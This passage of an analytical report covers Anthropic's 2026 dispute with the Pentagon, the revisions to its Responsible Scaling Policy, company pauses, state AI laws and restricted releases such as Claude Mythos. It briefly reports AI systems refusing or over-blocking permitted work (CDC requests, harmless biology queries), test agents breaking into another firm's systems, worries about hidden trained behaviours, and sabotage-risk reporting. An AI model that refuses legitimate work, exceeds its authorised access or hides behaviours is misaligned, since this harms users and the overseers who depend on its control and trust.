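In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

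Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic said that evening that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

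On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), the government had previously applied this label only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei.

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its defence-related revenue by between half and all, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case so far of a company keeping a limit on surveillance despite a strong and immediate reason to drop it.

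### Why the Pentagon called Claude a risk

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

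Some of these worries had a basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would need to call them for permission to make an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as giving a supplier a veto.

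The technical claim was much weaker. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic also could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so the two prohibitions depended entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train future versions to behave differently. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but no test is certain to find a hidden behaviour.

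### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could hear a challenge under one of the laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

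Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech. The same restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

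On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company meant well. They responded to its point about installed models by saying that the military needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they were also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

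Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

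Both rulings can stand because the two laws differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On the majority's view, other companies that set their own limits may campaign publicly for AI safety, but the government can treat their refusal to lift a restriction as a security risk.

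Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon had already said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed Claude from Maven.

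### What OpenAI, Google and their employees did

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that the press later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was angry and criticising a direct competitor, so his description deserves some caution. But Hegseth had already ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use, and he had told Amodei that other suppliers did not object. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were also available to the military. Anthropic kept its limits, but insisting on them did not become an industry norm.

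In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people working in AI filed a brief arguing that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. These were among more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the two cases. Others came from groups including retired officers, former judges and Catholic theologians.

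In 2018 thousands of Google employees pressed their own employer to give up the Maven contract, whereas the much smaller group that signed the 2026 brief defended a competitor's right to refuse a contract. This required nothing of OpenAI or Google. The brief could help Anthropic in court, but it gave the signers' own employers little reason to adopt the same limits.

### A public pledge compared with a contract term

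| | Google's surveillance clause | Anthropic's surveillance clause |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Public statement | Term of use in contracts |
| People covered | Everyone, in principle | Americans |
| Who could remove it | Google alone | Anthropic, at its customer's request |
| Main weakness | No outside enforcement | Customer can retaliate, and Anthropic cannot see violations |
| Result | Deleted in February 2025 | Kept in February 2026, at the cost of the Pentagon's business |

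Google could delete its surveillance pledge at any time without notice. No customer had agreed to it, so nobody could sue over its removal. Anthropic's limits were harder to drop quietly because they were terms of a contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, and Anthropic had to agree or refuse on a definite date. The request also became public, so agreeing would have damaged Anthropic's reputation.

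A contract term is vulnerable because it gives a powerful customer something specific to attack. Hegseth had no reason in 2025 to punish Google for its principles, since Google had removed the relevant part itself. Contract terms also bind only those who sign them. Once the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, Anthropic's clause no longer protected Americans from military surveillance.

Anthropic was able to refuse partly because it had many other customers and a product the government still wanted. In April, while the lawsuits continued, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The Pentagon had also given itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests that it could not replace the model immediately. A smaller supplier with one large military contract would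 have been in a far worse position.

### Who should decide which uses are acceptable?

The best argument against Anthropic's limits is democratic. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or cut a budget, and courts can stop an illegal programme, but nobody elected Amodei. If suppliers may decide which lawful operations their products support, national policy depends partly on the opinions of a few executives, and their successors may have worse ones. A company could refuse to help defend an ally because it does business with the attacker. Soldiers also need to know before an operation that their tools will work, and the Pentagon cannot easily manage a different set of prohibitions for every supplier. Amodei himself accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

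This is a strong argument against letting a supplier approve individual operations, but a less convincing one against limits both sides agree on in advance. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The supplier may also know more than the government about what its product cannot safely do, which was much of Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons.

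The appeal to law also has limits for surveillance. Officials first decide for themselves whether their programme is lawful, often in secret, and the people they watch may never learn enough to challenge it in court. Laws written before AI could analyse millions of records cheaply may permit surveillance that legislators never considered. The democratic remedy is for Congress to update them, but it has not passed a law on face recognition in the years since Amazon and Microsoft asked for one. A supplier's refusal can draw legislators' attention to the problem and give them time to act, though it is a poor substitute for a law.

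Someone who thinks governments should always decide can still object to the penalty. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, which Lin's ruling preserved, but the argument does not obviously support treating an openly stated contract term as a threat comparable to sabotage. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, a company that sells to the military with limits and later refuses to lift them may be worse off than one that never sold to it. Companies with doubts would then have good reason to avoid military work or to accept every lawful use from the start.

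## Promises to pause: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its main safety policy. It left out the company's best-known promise, to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. Anthropic explained the change mainly by pointing to its competitors, and the Pentagon dispute does not appear to have caused it.

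Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, no AI company had issued anything like it before, and 11 others have since adopted similar frameworks.

### How a conditional commitment works

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a specific step, such as pausing, if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. The developer describes a dangerous capability, known as a threshold, and decides which safeguards a model with that capability would need. It also tests its models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops training it or delays its release.

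A promise to pause is easy to make because the company gives up little until a model nears a threshold. That can also make the promise useful, since the company may agree in advance to a step it would resist once it had a finished model to sell.

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-2 models might give some information about bioweapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

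### One dangerous model under two policies

Suppose Anthropic is halfway through training a model when tests show it could guide someone with a biology degree through making and releasing a deadly pathogen. The security team needs three more months to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model without safeguards. The filters meant to block dangerous answers are still easy to bypass.

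Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would compare the model's help with what a person could learn from search engines and textbooks. This model would clearly add to the risk, so it would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic would have to stop training for the three months, until criminals were unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and even a government could do so only at significant expense. It would also have to write tests for the next level, ASL-4, before resuming. After training, it could not release the model until experts had tried hard to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe.

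Anthropic's commitments would have applied even if a competitor were selling an equally dangerous model. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, for models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, whatever its competitors do. It has had these protections since May 2025, so in most cases it could simply apply them to a new model.

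Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. If it fell short, the policy would not require it to stop, but it would have to discuss the gap in a public report and explain why the model's benefits justified the risk. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even its unconditional promises.

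| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards promised | ASL-3 security before further training, ASL-3 testing before release | ASL-3 protections or better |
| If they are not ready | Pause training, delay release | No set step, but report the risk and justify continuing |
| If a competitor's model is equally dangerous | No change | Anthropic may use this to justify continuing, if its board and trust approve |

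The trust in the last row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.0 does contain promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors, but they depend on what other companies do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
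| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These two promises to delay would not help in the bioweapons example. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could greatly speed up research in a field such as AI, and Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. A model could be very good at biology without meeting that threshold.

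Even for highly capable models, the appendix would not require Anthropic to delay in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards. A pause that began while Anthropic was ahead could end once others caught up. Amodei has said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so such a pause would probably be short.

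Anthropic also needs evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which those companies have good reason to keep secret. It concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether one of these situations applies.

### What else Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic stopped defining future safety levels such as ASL-4. Its older policy also had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the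 risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for such models.

Anthropic weakened its security promises for future models. It now recommends RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, but does not promise to reach it alone. It did not lower its existing protections. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns, the kind of restriction Kokotajlo refused to accept at OpenAI.

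The main additions make Anthropic's decisions easier to inspect. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. The report must describe the dangers, the tests and the safeguards, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. If Anthropic continues partly because other companies' models are also dangerous, the report must also analyze those competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

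Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own bioweapons filters than all the outsiders it paid to look for them. By Anthropic's own assessment, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

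Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will mostly be assessing its own work.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

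Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it; clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
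| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; lets Anthropic show full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees rather than all cleared staff |

Version 3.1 did not restore the old promise. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, which leaves the decision to the company.

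The changes to the AI research threshold matter because the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review can apply only after a model crosses it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross it. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

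Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress would have doubled if a single year produced that 81-fold gain.

AI tools could greatly speed up research without meeting this second test. If they doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would look normal and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic argues that progress might then continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. The test is a sensible way to identify runaway progress, but it means the strictest parts of the policy may not apply until AI is already doing much of the research.

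### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly succeeded. It had led the company to build better filters for bioweapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this had mostly not happened.

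Part of the problem was that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This made it hard to convince others that a model had reached a threshold.

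Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Some safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

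Williams and Freund point out that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a danger threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing these automatic consequences makes it easier for the company to be honest about a model's risks, but also easier to release the model despite them.

The argument about competition is reasonable but does not fully explain the change, because Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it explicitly refused to treat their dangerous models as an excuse. If every leading company reasons that pausing alone would only help the others, none will pause, even if all would prefer to. A lone pause might also have an effect that a report cannot, since Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and could have prompted others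 to act.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a binding commitment, or of making a loose one look binding. The company's own descriptions of the policy support the critics. Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

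In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The promise had also been weaker than it sounded since October 2024, when a footnote in the second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without equivalent protections. Few readers seem to have noticed the footnote. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct that impression.

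They themselves disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. As they studied it, they came to think that openly changing the policy was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor, or using the footnote to avoid it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also valued the new reports, especially because they cover models the public cannot use.

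However, they argued that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also said it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem, and warned that other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

A norm clearly eroded in this case, because Anthropic may now continue in circumstances where the 2023 policy required it to stop. But the promise to pause was never really tested. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it first needed them, in May 2025, and it wrote that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It removed the promise when keeping it was about to become difficult. It had followed the routine parts of the policy fairly well, and a review of the first year found only small lapses, such as finishing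 a set of tests three days late.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about competitors

Both of Anthropic's main rivals had already made their promises depend on competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

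Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, is looser. The company presents its safeguards largely as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

OpenAI therefore starts with strict requirements that it may relax, while Anthropic now starts with modest ones that it may have to tighten. OpenAI's approach is better if evidence about competitors is poor, because the strict requirements stay in place without it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions for relaxing them are met. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework too, after agents being tested broke into another company's systems.

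### Has any company actually paused?

By December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported pausing some work for safety reasons, but it is unclear whether a threshold in either company's policy required the pauses.

Anthropic's case is the better documented. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

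Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It planned to wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

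This looks like the kind of pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, but it came nine months after the company removed the promise. Amodei described it as a voluntary decision to meet a higher standard and did not say that a threshold had triggered it. In the same essay he called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

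It is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot see Anthropic's training schedule, though the company has begun working with independent evaluators with access similar to employees'.

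Some critics also thought a short delay would not address the main problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposals for new laws, but he argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's safety practices remain "woefully inadequate" and that the company encourages others to race by competing to build the best model.

OpenAI's pause may be more closely connected to its policy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity danger in OpenAI's 2025 framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.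 The framework calls for halting development at this level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve their safeguards and security. This is thin evidence, and the framework may not have been the reason, since the break-in had already given OpenAI cause to slow down. If the framework did require the pause, it would be the first known case of a frontier developer keeping a promise to pause.

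### Which promises became law

Three US states have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Williams and Freund note that these developers must also report on catastrophic risks every quarter. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for not following their own published frameworks.

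New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. This requirement goes further than the yearly check in Anthropic's policy, since a company can cancel a voluntary check by rewriting its policy.

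None of these duties requires a company to pause when a model reaches a particular capability. In November 2026, Amodei was still asking for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

California could still enforce a pause under SB 53 if a developer had promised one in the framework it published under the law. Anthropic, however, meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Any company with two such documents has a reason to keep its most demanding promises out of the one the state can enforce, although there is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic's decision to drop the pause.

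## Restricted release: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A company that has built a dangerous model can also let only some people use it, or block some of its abilities. Restricting a release this way costs the company less than pausing training, because development continues and some customers still pay. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software.

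### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a short opening for several coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam, phishing and abuse. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

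OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Some other developers followed its example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest versions of a similar model called Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size model.

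Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 that month. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students had never worked on language models and adapted the code that Grover's developers had shared. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran. OpenAI's lead was therefore about six months.

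When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the final release added little to what was available. It is hard to say whether the caution prevented any harm, since GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to interest criminals. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators improved.

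### What prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Its programming skill made it very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. It could also write exploits, the code that carries out such an attack. Anthropic wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at both tasks, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In one case, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website.

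Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, supported the general claim. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks.

Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and set prices of $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

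In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

### What defenders found in the first weeks

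Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems and considered 400 of them serious.

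Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Finding flaws in them was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic or an outside security firm usually had to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody had already fixed it, and write a report before a maintainer could start work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

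### Fable and Mythos

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for less than it had planned. As with its promises to pause, Anthropic itself judged whether it had met its condition.

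Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, released on the same day, share a base model, according to The Decoder (*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic kept this arrangement in the current versions, released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

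If someone asked for a working exploit against a hospital's database, Fable 5.1 would refuse or pass the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. Mythos relaxes these safeguards for users Anthropic has vetted, such as a security team testing its own hospital's systems.

The arrangement lets Anthropic sell the model widely while still controlling the most dangerous uses. But Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so anyone who gets around its safeguards can use those abilities. The safeguards also block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to an update that substantially reduced the number of harmless biology requests that Fable 5 blocked.

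### How far open models are behind

Restricting a model gives defenders time only until someone releases an equally capable one without restrictions. That model will most likely be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. If an open model scores 60 in October and a closed model first scored 60 in April, the lag is six months.

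In October 2026, the *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group, put open models' lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The estimate used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capabilities index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

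Much of the difference probably comes from the skill being measured, since a model can be nearly as good as its rivals at general tasks and much worse at hacking. Epoch's own estimate for general capability, published in May, was four months, close to Raschka's. The two analyses also used different open models, seven weeks apart. The choice of tests matters too. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

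The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to Mythos, but it may not last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

It is also unclear whether any open model has matched Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch's October estimate gives a range of mid-March to mid-April, which includes 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Closed competitors may have caught up sooner. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity less than five months after that announcement.

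*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. AISI's measurements suggest that this was premature, since even four months can be useful, depending on how many flaws people can fix in that time.

### How much software people can repair in six months

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software.

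| 2026 | Candidate flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

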